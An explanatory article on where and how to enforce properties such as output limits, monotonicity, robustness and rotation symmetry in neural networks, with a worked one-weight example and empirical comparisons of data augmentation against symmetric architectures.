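# Where to enforce a property in a neural network: data, architecture, training, projection or repair

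## Properties, five places to enforce them and three strengths of result

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers collect examples of inputs paired with the outputs they want, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights until the function closely reproduces the examples. People use functions trained this way to recognise speech, read medical scans and forecast the weather.

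In many uses, the function must also obey a rule, regardless of what the examples contain. For example, a recommended dose must stay inside the therapeutic range. The predicted remaining life of a machine must not go up as it ages. Two job applicants with the same qualifications must get the same score. Researchers call such a rule a property, and they call making a network obey it property enforcement.

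Training on examples does not by itself ensure that a network satisfies a property. *SMILE* (Francobaldi, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Bologna, gives several reasons. Data are scarce and noisy, and sometimes contradict the property. The training algorithm rarely finds the best possible weights. Even with plentiful clean data and a perfect algorithm, training would give only statistical assurance in the region the data cover and none outside it. An engineer who needs the property to hold therefore has to enforce it in the data, in the network's design, during training or in the finished network. The choice affects the network's accuracy and how strong an assurance can be given about it.

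### Networks, training and the pipeline

A network consists of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x and computes Ax + b, where the matrix A and the list b hold the layer's weights. It then applies a simple function to every entry of the result, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output of one layer is the input of the next.

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, shows how much a network's behaviour depends on its weights. One small network computes max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂, which is exactly the larger of its two inputs. Another has the same layout but different weights, such as 0.33 and 1.13, and appears to approximate the maximum. It returns 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). If the output must never fall below the larger input, the first two answers pass but the third fails, and a glance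 at the weights would not reveal this failure.

Training uses a dataset of pairs (x, y) and a loss, a number that measures how far the output f(x) is from the desired output y, typically the squared difference. The usual algorithm, gradient descent, runs a small batch of examples through the network, computes how the loss would change if each weight moved a little, moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. A network's loss has many separate valleys, so gradient descent finds good weights but doesn't prove that they are the best.

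This step is part of a longer pipeline. Engineers collect and prepare the data, choose an architecture (the layout of the layers, without the weight values), train the network, measure its error on examples held back from training, and deploy it. That error is the standard test of quality, but a network can do very well on it and still break a rule on inputs missing from the test set.

### The form of a property

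A single formula covers most of the rules that people try to enforce. Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi (2025), in *SMiLE*, write it as follows:

for all x₁, …, xₖ in X: Q(x₁, …, xₖ) ⇒ R(f(x₁), …, f(xₖ))

X is the set of possible inputs, f is the network, Q is a condition on inputs and R is a condition on outputs. The property holds if the outputs satisfy R whenever the inputs satisfy Q. A counterexample is a set of inputs that satisfies Q but whose outputs violate R, and one counterexample is enough to refute the property.

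An output limit, such as f(x) ≤ 1 for all x between 0 and 1, is the simplest case. It has k = 1, meaning we can check each input alone. Properties with k at most 1 are called trace properties.

Monotonicity is a relational property, because it constrains how the outputs for two inputs compare: for all x and x′, if x ≤ x′ then f(x) ≤ f(x′). No single input can violate a relational property, and such properties are harder to check. Francobaldi and colleagues describe the usual workaround, which is to put several copies of the network side by side and treat them as one bigger network.

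Robustness around a data point means that small changes to a known input don't change the network's output. For a photograph x₀ of a traffic sign and a small distance δ, the network must give f(x) = f(x₀) for all x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ. Only x varies, so this is a trace property. It is also local, because it applies only to inputs near x₀. The output limit and monotonicity are global, because they apply across the whole input space, even far from any data.

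Which scope makes sense depends on the inputs. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) point out in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* that a small ball around an image contains other valid images, while a small ball around the numerical code of a sentence may contain no other sentence. For a controller that reads speeds and distances, each number has a physical meaning, so an engineer can write down a global region, such as all inputs where the intruder is closer than a given distance.

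The same word can also cover rules of very different scope. Robustness for every pair of nearby inputs is a global relational property with k = 2. Fixing one input to a data point turns it into the local trace property above, and fixing both reduces k to 0, which leaves a statement about two particular outputs. Francobaldi's thesis applies the same reduction to monotonicity and fairness, and several of the methods it lists for them enforce only a version with one or both inputs fixed. It therefore helps to check which version the term "monotone network" refers to in a given paper.

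Some requirements do not fit the form. Physical laws written as differential equations, such as the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids, relate a function to its own rates of change. Group fairness criteria such as demographic parity compare statistics over a population, for example the shares of men and women who get a loan, so no short list of inputs can serve as a counterexample. Privacy concerns the use of the training data, and explainability concerns what a user can understand. A strict reading of the form also excludes any R that depends on the inputs, such as "the output is at least as large as each input". Francobaldi names extending the form to such cases as future work.

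A property also does not fully describe correct behaviour. Bollig asks when a classifier of animal pictures is correct. Presumably it is correct when it labels dogs as dogs and cats as cats, but anyone who could define mathematically which pictures show a dog would hardly need a network. People can write down only part of what they want. The function that returns 0 for every input obeys the output limit, is monotone and is perfectly robust, but it is useless. Enforcement therefore always aims both to satisfy the property and to fit the data.

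### Checking a property

A verifier decides whether a trained network has a property, in practice by searching for a counterexample. As *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes, the search either returns an input that breaks the property or proves that none exists. Such a proof means that the property holds for every input in the region, whereas an ordinary test covers only the input that the tester ran.

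A verifier is sound if every property it reports as valid is valid, and complete if it reports every valid property as valid. Bollig proves that a sound and complete algorithm exists for ReLU networks and conditions built from linear inequalities. But networks can have millions of weights, which makes running time a problem, so most practical verifiers give up soundness or completeness.

A small example shows how a verifier can be sound but incomplete. Suppose a network has two inner neurons that both output x, for x between 0 and 1, and returns their difference, which is always 0. A fast verifier that tracks only the range of each neuron computes a range of 0 to 1 for both, and therefore −1 to 1 for the difference, so it cannot confirm that the output stays below 0.5. This verifier is sound because its range contains every real output, but it is incomplete because it raises false alarms.

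Attack algorithms have the opposite weakness. They follow the gradient towards inputs that break the property, and anything they find is a real counterexample. But finding none doesn't prove that the property holds, because the search covers only part of the region. These algorithms are complete in the sense just defined but not sound, so specialists in formal verification treat them as testing tools.

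### Enforcement as constrained training

Ordinary training minimises the loss over all settings of the weights. Enforcement adds a condition:

minimise the loss of f on the data, subject to: for all x₁, …, xₖ in X, Q ⇒ R

This is much harder than it looks because "for all" imposes infinitely many constraints, one for each choice of inputs. In the worst case it is harder than verification, as *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) shows for robustness, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory.

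How enforcing a property affects accuracy depends on whether the data agree with it. Francobaldi contrasts machine wear with hiring. A machine's condition only deteriorates, so data on wear agree with a monotonicity rule, and enforcing the rule may even improve predictions when data are few or noisy. Past hiring decisions can contain the discrimination that a fairness rule forbids. When they do, a model that obeys the rule must match those records less well, and the drop in measured accuracy is partly an artefact of measuring against biased answers.

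### Three stages, six approaches, five places

Francobaldi sorts enforcement methods by when they deal with the condition. Before training, an engineer can transform the data or design the architecture. During training, the engineer can use regularisation or projection. After training, the engineer can purify inputs or outputs, or repair the model itself. These six approaches reduce to five places if purification and model repair are grouped together, since both start from a finished network that someone wants to fix.

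- Data transformation adds, relabels, alters or removes training examples. Adding rotated copies of every image is the familiar case. Training then runs as usual.
- Architecture design builds the network so that the property holds for every setting of its weights. Training runs as usual here too, and cannot break the property.
- Training regularisation adds a penalty to the loss. The total becomes (loss on the data) + λ · (size of the worst violation), and the number λ sets how much the violation counts. Finding the worst violation is itself a search for a counterexample, so the quality of the result depends heavily on how thorough that search is.
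- Projection moves something to the nearest allowed point as part of training. Output projection appends a final step that replaces a forbidden output with the nearest allowed one. This step has to be fast and has to let gradients through. Weight projection corrects the weights after each step of gradient descent. It needs no gradient, but it does need a workable way to find nearby weights that satisfy the property.
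- Post-training repair covers every fix to a finished network. Weight repair changes the weights as little as possible. Input or output correction leaves them alone and cleans up what goes in or comes out while the network is in use.

Sorting methods by pipeline stage predates the thesis. In *Informed Machine Learning*, von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019) surveyed ways to bring prior knowledge, such as physical equations or logical rules, into learning. In their survey, knowledge enters through the training data, the hypothesis set (the functions that the architecture can represent), the learning algorithm or the final hypothesis (the trained model). Their examples closely match the places above: simulated data, convolutional layers that encode the fact that an object stays the same when it moves across an image, and extra loss terms for the laws of physics. At the last step, however,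 the survey mostly describes consistency checks that discard or flag suspicious predictions, while Francobaldi describes methods that change the answer or the weights.

Fairness research uses a similar division. The survey *Bias in Data-driven AI Systems* (2020) separates pre-processing of the data, in-processing in the algorithm and post-processing of the model. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) covers 341 publications, of which 123 used pre-processing, 212 in-processing and 56 post-processing, with some using more than one. In-processing was the most common, but its popularity among researchers is only weak evidence that it works best.

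### Three strengths of result

The place where a method acts does not determine what we can conclude about the model it produces. Francobaldi uses the term "enforcer" for a method meant to produce a model that satisfies a property, and distinguishes three strengths of result.

A heuristic enforcer makes violations rarer, as measured on test data, but doesn't prove that the property holds. A certified enforcer produces a model that returns each answer with either a certificate that the property holds for that input or a warning that it may not. Whoever runs the model can then ignore flagged answers or hand them to a person. A guaranteed enforcer produces a model that satisfies the property throughout the property's stated scope.

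A guarantee for the whole input space is much stronger than a guarantee for twenty listed inputs, though both count as guarantees. A guarantee is also not always possible. Francobaldi notes that over a continuous input space, only a classifier that always gives the same answer can be robust around every input. Any other classifier switches from one class to another somewhere, and a tiny change to an input right next to that boundary can change its class. Certification is the most one can realistically ask for in this case, because the model can raise a warning near the boundary.

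The thesis lists 25 representative methods and grades each of them. Grouped by place, the grades fall out like this:

| Place | Heuristic | Certified | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data transformation | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Architecture design | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Training regularisation | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Projection | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Post-training repair | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The list is a selection, so the counts indicate a pattern but not how common each kind is. There are reasons for the pattern. Changing the data still lets training reach weight settings that violate the property, while building the property into the architecture removes those settings. Penalties appear in all three columns because their strength depends on the verifier inside the training loop. An attack gives a heuristic result, while a sound verifier can give a stronger one if training brings the violation down to zero. Among the repair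 methods marked as guaranteed, the two that repair weights secure only a finite set of inputs, in one case with their surroundings. The grades are also open to dispute, since the thesis's table marks the fairness method CertiFair as guaranteed, while the accompanying text refers to certified guarantees.

*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) arranges much the same material on a single scale, from networks trained without requirements, through networks trained with requirements as constraints, to networks that are correct by design. Checks after training are a further option. The scale works as a rough guide, but it combines where a property is enforced with how strong the result is, and the row for training regularisation suggests keeping the two separate.

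### One weight, five places

The smallest possible network, f(x) = wx, has one weight. Let the data be two points, 0.6 at x = 0.5 and 1.2 at x = 1, and let the property be the output limit f(x) ≤ 1 for all x in [0, 1]. On that interval, a positive w gives its largest output at x = 1, so the property holds exactly when w ≤ 1. Checking that inequality is therefore a sound and complete verifier, but real networks have no check this simple.

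The summed squared error is (0.5w − 0.6)² + (w − 1.2)², which simplifies to 1.25(w − 1.2)². Unconstrained training gives w = 1.2 and zero error, but the output then exceeds the limit when x is above about 0.83. The data contradict the property because one label is 1.2. Any model that obeys the limit misses that label by at least 0.2, so its summed squared error is at least 0.04.

| Change | w | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Error on the original data |
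|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Label 1.2 clipped to 1 | 1.04 | 0.52 | 1.04 | 0.032 |
| Penalty 0.5 · max(0, w − 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Penalty 10 · max(0, w − 1)² | 1.022 | 0.511 | 1.022 | 0.040 |
| w written as a sigmoid | just under 1 | just under 0.5 | just under 1 | just over 0.05 |
| Weight projection | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Output ceiling min(wx, 1) | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.04 |
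| Weight repair from 1.2 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 |

Changing the training data can reduce the violation without removing it. Clipping the offending label from 1.2 to 1 makes every label obey the limit, but the trained model still breaks it because of the other point. That point's label, 0.6 at x = 0.5, is within the limit, but a straight line through it and the origin reaches 1.2 at x = 1. Deleting the offending point works even less well, because the remaining point alone gives w = 1.2 again. Repeating the clipped point n times gives w = 1 + 0.1/(0.5 + 2n), which approaches 1 as n grows but always stays above it. Data of this kind is therefore a heuristic enforcer, since adding more of it shrinks the violation but never eliminates it.

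A penalty keeps the data and changes the loss to 1.25(w − 1.2)² + λ · max(0, w − 1). For w above 1, the slope is 2.5(w − 1.2) + λ, which is zero at w = 1.2 − 0.4λ. So λ = 0.25 gives w = 1.1, and λ = 0.5 gives exactly 1. Raising λ further leaves w at 1, because below 1 the penalty is zero and the data term still falls as w increases.

Squaring the violation looks like a detail and changes the outcome. The minimum now lies at w = 1 + 0.5/(2.5 + 2λ), which exceeds 1 for every finite λ: 1.022 at λ = 10, about 1.0025 at λ = 100. The slope of the squared term fades to nothing as w approaches 1, while the slope of the data term there is still −0.5, so the data always win the last stretch. (Adding λ copies of a new data point, output 1 at x = 1, to the original data has the same effect, which is one way to see why augmentation stalls too.)

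Both results are instances of general theory. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) proves that solutions with a quadratic penalty approach the constrained solution as the penalty grows without bound. A penalty with a kink, like max(0, w − 1), can yield a feasible solution at a finite λ. *Testing Approximate Stationarity Concepts for Piecewise Affine Functions* (2025) describes such "exact" penalties. The threshold 0.5 is the Lagrange multiplier of the problem, the rate at which the best achievable error falls as one relaxes the limit.

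The difference also appears in real training. *Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach* (2026) compared linear and quadratic penalties on a task of classifying and reconstructing handwritten digits. For all but one of the quadratic settings, at least one linear penalty gave better accuracy and satisfied more of the constraints. In the exception, the quadratic penalty was so weak that training practically ignored the constraints.

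Because of the kink, gradient descent with λ = 1 and a step size of 0.1 does not settle at w = 1. It moves back and forth across it, from 1.02 to 0.965 to 1.024, and a run that stops above 1 violates the property. The engineer still has to check w ≤ 1 at the end, which for a real network requires a verifier. Without that check, the property is likely to hold but not guaranteed.

Deep learning practice often uses a cruder penalty, on the quantity itself rather than on its excess over the limit. The loss is then 1.25(w − 1.2)² + cw, and training gives w = 1.2 − 0.4c. At c = 0.5, w is 1, as it should be. At c = 1, w is 0.8 and the error is 0.2, four times the smallest error a straight line can have while satisfying the property. This is over-enforcement, which means restricting a model more than the property demands and losing accuracy as a result. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025),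 in *Position*, object to this practice wherever a requirement is non-negotiable, but explicitly exempt the classical penalties on violations. They argue that c sets the trade-off between error and constraint, while the engineer wants to set a limit. In a case they replicate, half of a network's weights had to be removed, and finding an acceptable coefficient took seven training runs.

Worse, there may be no coefficient that gives the right answer. In their example, the task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x ≤ ε, and the solution is x = arcsin ε. Minimising cos x + c · sin x instead gives π/2 for every c below 1, which breaks the constraint, and 0 for every c above 1, which satisfies the constraint but makes cos x larger than necessary. Penalising only the amount by which sin x exceeds ε, with weight λ, gives the right minimum if λ is large enough (above 2 when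 ε = 0.6). However, π/2 is still a local minimum, and gradient descent that starts near it will end there.

Ramirez and colleagues prefer to adapt the coefficient, raising it while the constraint fails and lowering it when there is slack. In the one-weight model, with full retraining between adjustments of step size 1, the coefficient goes through 0, 0.2, 0.32 and 0.392 towards 0.5, which nobody had to guess in advance, and w goes through 1.2, 1.12, 1.072 and 1.043 towards 1. However, w approaches the limit from above, where the constraint is violated, so the final check is still necessary.

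Architecture design makes the check unnecessary. If we write w as a sigmoid, w = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ), and train v instead, w lies strictly between 0 and 1 for every value of v, and the output stays below the limit. The property holds before the first training step and even after a training run that went badly. The model cannot reach the best allowed value, w = 1, although v can grow until the difference is negligible. It also cannot use negative weights, even though they satisfy the limit. That does no harm with these data, but with data that slope downwards the model would be stuck near a flat line. The hard part of this approach is finding a formula that covers exactly the allowed functions. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) notes that sigmoids and similar functions can enforce simple box constraints with little computation but cannot express constraints that tie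 several outputs together.

Weight projection trains the ordinary model but sets w to 1 after any gradient step that leaves it above 1. Starting at w = 0 with a step size of 0.2, training moves w to 0.6, then 0.9, then 1.05, which the projection resets to 1. Every later step overshoots again, and the projection resets it to 1. The result is the best straight line that satisfies the property, with an error of 0.05.

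Output projection reaches an error of 0.04, the lowest possible for any compliant model. The ceiling min(wx, 1) changes the output only where the line is too high, so w can stay at 1.2 and the answer at x = 0.5 stays correct. The extra accuracy comes from the function no longer being a straight line. However, where the ceiling is active, a small change in w doesn't affect the output, so that point contributes nothing to the gradient. If training starts with w above 2, the ceiling is active at both data points, the gradient is zero, and w never changes.

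Someone could also train without the ceiling and add it afterwards as an output correction. Both routes lead to the same function in this example, but they can give different results. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that enforcing constraints only after training may give suboptimal results. This happens in the example if the label at x = 1 is 2 instead of 1.2. Plain training then settles on w = 1.84, a compromise between the two points. Adding the ceiling afterwards corrects the output at x = 1 but leaves an output of 0.92 at x = 0.5, where the label is 0.6, so the total error is about 1.10. With the ceiling in place during training, the label of 2 no longer affects the fit once w passes 1, so w settles at 1.2 and the total error is 1.

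Weight repair takes the finished model, with w = 1.2, and looks for the smallest change that restores the property, which is to set w = 1. This gives the same line as weight projection. In a larger network the two methods can give different results, because training continues after each projection and can adjust the other weights to compensate, whereas no training follows a one-off repair. Repair can also change outputs that were already correct. At x = 0.5 the original model gave 0.6, which was correct and well within the limit, but the repaired model gives 0.5.

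## Rotation symmetry: more data or a symmetric architecture

Rotation symmetry in a real network has no check as simple as the single inequality in the one-weight model, because it concerns every input and all its rotated copies. An engineer can try to teach the network this symmetry with more data or build it into the architecture, and researchers have compared these two approaches in detail.

### Invariance and equivariance

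A group is a set of transformations that includes doing nothing, a way to undo each transformation in the set, and the result of applying any two of them in a row. The rotations by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° form a group of four.

A network f is invariant under a group if f(gx) = f(x) for every input x and every transformation g in the group. It is equivariant if f(gx) = g f(x), so that transforming the input transforms the output to match. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2026) illustrates the difference with a molecule. Rotating the molecule doesn't change its energy, so a network that predicts the energy should be invariant. The forces on its atoms rotate with it, so a network that predicts the forces should be equivariant.

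For each rotation g, invariance and equivariance are global relational properties with k = 2. In both cases, Q is the condition x′ = gx. R is f(x′) = f(x) for invariance and f(x′) = g f(x) for equivariance.

Ordinary layers do not have these properties by default. For example, a half-turn reverses the arrow (1, 1). Applying ReLU and then the half-turn gives (−1, −1), but applying the half-turn first gives (0, 0).

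### Training on rotated copies

Augmentation means training on transformed copies of the data. Each time an image comes up in training, the program rotates it by a random angle and keeps the label, or rotates the label too if the output should be equivariant. (Other data transformations change labels, as in work on fairness, or filter out text, as with language models.)

Like other changes to the data, augmentation is heuristic, since it doesn't guarantee that the outputs for a new image and its rotated copy will agree. *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026) measures the disagreement that remains. After the image classifier VMamba was trained with random rotations of up to 180° either way, its accuracy still varied from 85.0% to 86.5% across quarter-turn rotations of the test images. This training also lowered its accuracy on upright images from 87.96% to 86.50%. A version with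 rotation symmetry built in stayed between 88.44% and 88.58% across the same rotations.

Networks can learn rotation symmetry from some kinds of data even when the samples are not deliberately rotated. In *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks* (2026), networks trained on turbulent flow came closer to equivariance as the number of training samples grew, with or without added rotations. The effect was stronger in the middle of the channel than near the wall, presumably because the wall gives the flow a preferred direction.

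### Sharing weights and averaging outputs

An ordinary convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image and records how strongly each patch matches it. The weights are the same everywhere, so shifting the image shifts the record. A group convolution extends this sharing to rotations by applying the same filter in four orientations and keeping a record for each. Turning the image by 90° turns each record and moves it into the next of four slots, in a cycle. Later layers are built to preserve this pattern, and ReLU preserves it too because it acts on each number separately. Averaging over the slots and positions at the end guarantees an output that is invariant to these rotations, whatever the weights.

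The computation required grows with the size of the group, as Lippmann and Hamprecht explain, and finite groups cover three-dimensional rotations poorly. Networks for molecules therefore often use scalars, vectors or more complex geometric objects as features, and combine them only through operations that respect rotation.

Group averaging needs no special layers. It runs any network f on every transformed copy of the input and averages the results. With r for a quarter-turn:

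F(x) = ¼ [f(x) + f(rx) + f(r²x) + f(r³x)]

Suppose the four outputs are 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6, which average 0.75. If the image is already turned by 90°, the same numbers appear in the order 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.9, and the average is still 0.75. Starting with the image turned by 180° or 270° also only reorders the numbers.

This works because the four turns form a group. If we leave out the last turn, the average changes from 0.8 for the original image to 0.7 for the image turned by 90°. Averaging over a random sample of all possible angles also gives only approximate invariance, for the same reason. For an equivariant output, we have to turn each result back to the original orientation before averaging.

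Averaging requires running the network four times per input instead of once. An engineer can include it during training, which makes it part of the architecture, or add it to a trained network as an output correction. Either way, the output is invariant, but it may not be accurate. If f was trained only on upright images, the average combines one good output with three poor ones.

Canonicalisation avoids the repeated runs by first rotating each input to a standard pose. It is less reliable when an input has no clear pose. Lippmann and Hamprecht describe an almost perfect sphere with a tiny dent that determines the pose. Moving the dent barely changes the object but can rotate the pose by a large angle, so the network's output can jump.

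### Photographs: an advantage that shrinks with data

Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, compared rotation augmentation with a symmetric architecture on nine image datasets with between 3,300 and 262,000 training images. They modified ConvNeXt, a standard convolutional network, to share its filters across quarter-turns. Trained from scratch, the modified network beat the standard one on all nine datasets, by an average of 10.26 percentage points, with a sixth of the weights. Adding quarter-turn augmentation to the standard network made it worse by an average of 7.71 points.

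However, the winning network is not invariant. Its internal features are equivariant, but its last layer gives each of the four orientations its own weights, so it can still use the fact that most photographs are upright. Hölzl and colleagues also tested a version with an invariant last step, which makes the whole network invariant. It beat the standard network by about 5.3 points on average, roughly half the headline gain. On SUN397, a collection of scenes, it lost 8 points, perhaps because the position of the sky helps identify a scene.

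The symmetric network's advantage over the standard one fell by 9.72 points for each tenfold increase in training data. On the fitted line, the advantage reaches zero at about 267,000 images, just beyond the size of the largest dataset. When both networks were pretrained on ImageNet-1K, a much larger collection of photographs, the standard one finished 2.84 points ahead.

Hölzl and colleagues conclude that symmetry compensates for scarce data and that the symmetry of the images doesn't predict the gain. Aircraft photographs, which have a clear upright orientation, gained 27.87 points, while tissue slides, which have none, gained 1.85. But the aircraft set was the second smallest of the nine and the slide set was the largest, so we can't separate the effect of image symmetry from that of dataset size by comparing these two.

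### Molecules: an advantage that grows with compute

A neural force field predicts the energy of a set of atoms and the force on each one, replacing slow quantum calculations. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained four architectures on up to 34 million molecular structures. For each architecture, the error followed a power law, error ≈ F · C^(−γ), where C is the training compute and F and γ are constants. A larger γ means extra compute helps more.

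| Architecture | Geometric features | γ | Error left after 10× compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Raw relative positions | 0.142 | 72% |
| EGNN | Arrows | 0.173 | 67% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles | 0.255 | 56% |
| eSEN | Higher-order geometric objects | 0.403 | 40% |

If these trends continue, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the ratio of the unconstrained network's error to eSEN's by about 1.8. For photographs, by contrast, more data closed the gap.

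Ngo and Ravanbakhsh added a penalty for errors on five rotated copies of each molecule, which multiplied the training compute by six but did not change γ. Averaging the unconstrained network's outputs over rotations at test time lowered F but not γ, and the benefit soon levelled off. When they reused 1% of the data a hundred times, augmentation prevented overfitting, but γ only returned to about 0.14.

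Exact symmetry cannot be the whole explanation, though. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all have it, yet their exponents range from 0.173 to 0.403. Within eSEN, allowing more complex geometric features raised γ, even though the simpler versions were just as symmetric. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from richer geometric features, which a symmetric design allows but does not guarantee. The experiments were at academic scale and did not include canonicalisation or the pretraining methods that some strong unconstrained models use.

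Other evidence on three-dimensional data is mixed. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh themselves cite work by Brehmer and colleagues in which networks trained with augmentation matched symmetric ones, given enough compute. Lippmann and Hamprecht report that networks using local canonicalisation improve faster as data are added, but that augmentation can be more accurate when data are scarce. Their findings are hard to reconcile with the photograph results, and they advise against any blanket rule.

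### The exchange rate between symmetry and data

*Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) used a small artificial task whose symmetry is known exactly. The inputs are points in a flat ring, and the label marks n identical petals around it, so a turn by 360°/n never changes the label. Theory suggests that a network with this symmetry built in should need about n times fewer examples. For n = 12, a network that averaged its output over the twelve turns reached 80% accuracy with 400 examples, while an unconstrained one needed 6,400. The estimated exchange rate across all n is much less certain, because its more cautious confidence interval includes zero and a rerun with finer steps in the number of examples was inconclusive.

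Adly also gave an unconstrained network all n rotated copies during training. When run once per input at test time, it never reached 80% for n of 3 or more, even with 6,400 examples. In a replication, it reached 80% for n = 3 but not for n of 4 or more. When Adly also averaged over the rotated copies at test time, the unconstrained network matched the symmetric one exactly throughout training.

The math nearly guarantees the exact match. Ordinary augmentation computes a separate loss for each copy, but Adly's version averaged the outputs over the copies and computed one loss from the average. When testing also averages the outputs, the two networks are the same function trained in the same way.

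This also helps explain why the single run failed. Suppose a positive score means "petal", and four copies of a petal point score 3, −1, 2 and −1. Two of the four scores are wrong, but the loss does little to correct them because the average, 0.75, gives the right answer. The result is therefore weak evidence against ordinary augmentation, but it does show that a fair comparison must allow both networks the same computation at test time.

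### Leaving symmetry out

AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins together with DNA, drugs and other molecules, has no built-in rotation symmetry. Its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, gave each amino acid its own frame of reference. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, replaced the part of the network that used these frames with one that works on raw atom coordinates, starting from random positions and removing the noise step by step. They found that the architecture did not need invariance or equivariance and omitted both to simplify it. They had already seen that removing most of the old part's complexity reduced AlphaFold 2's accuracy only slightly, and the frames were awkward to extend to molecules in general. The new part applies random rotations and shifts, a form of augmentation.

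Exact rotation symmetry also matters less for this task, because users mainly supply sequences, which have no orientation, and a correct structure is equally useful in any orientation.

In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why dropping the constraint can work. They trained small transformers without built-in rotation symmetry on three-dimensional shapes represented as sets of points, with a limited number of rotated copies of each shape, such as 16. A transformer sets the attention between two points, or how much one draws on the other, using a score xᵢᵀBxⱼ computed from their coordinates and a learned matrix B. If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score depends only on the points' distances from the origin and the angle between them, which rotation doesn't change. In the trained networks, attention barely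 changed when the shapes were rotated.

Transformers thus have a natural way to learn approximate rotation symmetry, but not every symmetry. Combinations of rotation and shifting were harder to learn than either alone, and stretches and shears, which change angles, were harder still. Santos-Escriche and colleagues conclude that how well augmentation substitutes for a symmetric architecture depends on the symmetry. Their networks were very small, so the mechanism may differ in a system like AlphaFold 3.

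### When training shows only some rotations

Augmentation can cover all rotations only if someone knows which symmetry group matters and applies it to every training example. Otherwise, the network has to generalize the symmetry from the examples it has seen. *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (2024) tests this with handwritten digits. The training set contained nine digits in all orientations and the tenth in every orientation except upright. Three common architectures did much worse on the missing upright digits, and training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help.

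Two other studies had more encouraging results. *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations* (2021) trained networks on some model aeroplanes seen from all sides and others seen from only a few. Some of the invariance learned on the first set carried over to unseen views of the second, perhaps because aeroplanes resemble one another more than digits do. The transformers of Santos-Escriche and colleagues also performed fairly well on rotations larger than those in training. Transfer can therefore happen, but an engineer can't rely on it.

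A symmetric architecture doesn't depend on such transfer. Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, trained networks to predict how a scene changes after an action, using only orientations within a 90° wedge. Turning the scene turns an equivariant network's prediction and the true outcome together, so the distance between them stays the same, and the network's error was identical in all orientations. Without augmentation, an ordinary network's error grew about 13-fold outside the wedge in two dimensions and 17-fold in three. Augmentation over the whole group reduced that factor to between 1.06 and 1.46.

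An equal error need not be small. In three dimensions, the equivariant network's error was about 0.43, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. Wang's tests were also small enough to run on a laptop.

### When the data are not symmetric

Enforcing the wrong symmetry can hurt performance. Adly included a network that averaged over the right number of rotations but at the wrong angle, so it mixed points with different labels. It did clearly worse than the correctly symmetric network. It also did worse than the unconstrained one, though that result is less certain.

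More commonly, the rule is true but the data have a preferred orientation. A chair is still a chair upside down, but most datasets show chairs upright. In *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025) measure this preference by training a second network to tell original examples from randomly rotated ones. An accuracy of 50% means the data have no detectable preferred orientation. On ModelNet40, a benchmark of three-dimensional objects, the accuracy was 93.9%.

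Orientation can be a useful clue. A handwritten 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, so rotation removes the easiest way to tell them apart. On ModelNet40, a network trained without augmentation classified 78.1% of the original test objects correctly, compared with 62.0% for one trained with augmentation and 60.1% for an equivariant network. But when Lawrence and colleagues rotated the test objects at random, the unaugmented network's accuracy fell to 16.9%, while the augmented network's was 62.4%. The better choice depends on whether objects will be upright in use.

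Molecules in the QM7b dataset also had strongly preferred orientations, but augmentation roughly halved the error in predicting their dipole moments, even on unrotated test molecules, and an equivariant network did better still. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that the results differed for molecules because their original orientations carry little information about the labels, and because small groups of atoms within a molecule point in many directions even when whole molecules are aligned. They recommend checking whether orientation alone predicts the label before enforcing the symmetry.

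### What exactness costs and when to pay

Specialised layers take work to run fast. The quarter-turn network of Hölzl and colleagues needed 37% fewer arithmetic operations than the standard one, but at first it processed less than half as many images per second. It matched the standard network's speed only after they reorganised its computations and tuned the compiler. Lippmann and Hamprecht add that symmetric networks can be hard to train, and that people's time for development and debugging is often scarcer than compute.

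That effort is easiest to justify when inputs will include orientations missing from the training data and a different answer for a rotated input would be a real fault. The case is stronger when labels are scarce. Hölzl and colleagues suggest building in symmetry when there are fewer than about 100,000 labelled images, though a good pretrained network can remove the advantage. The scaling results also make large force fields a strong candidate, provided the design has rich geometric features as well as symmetry.

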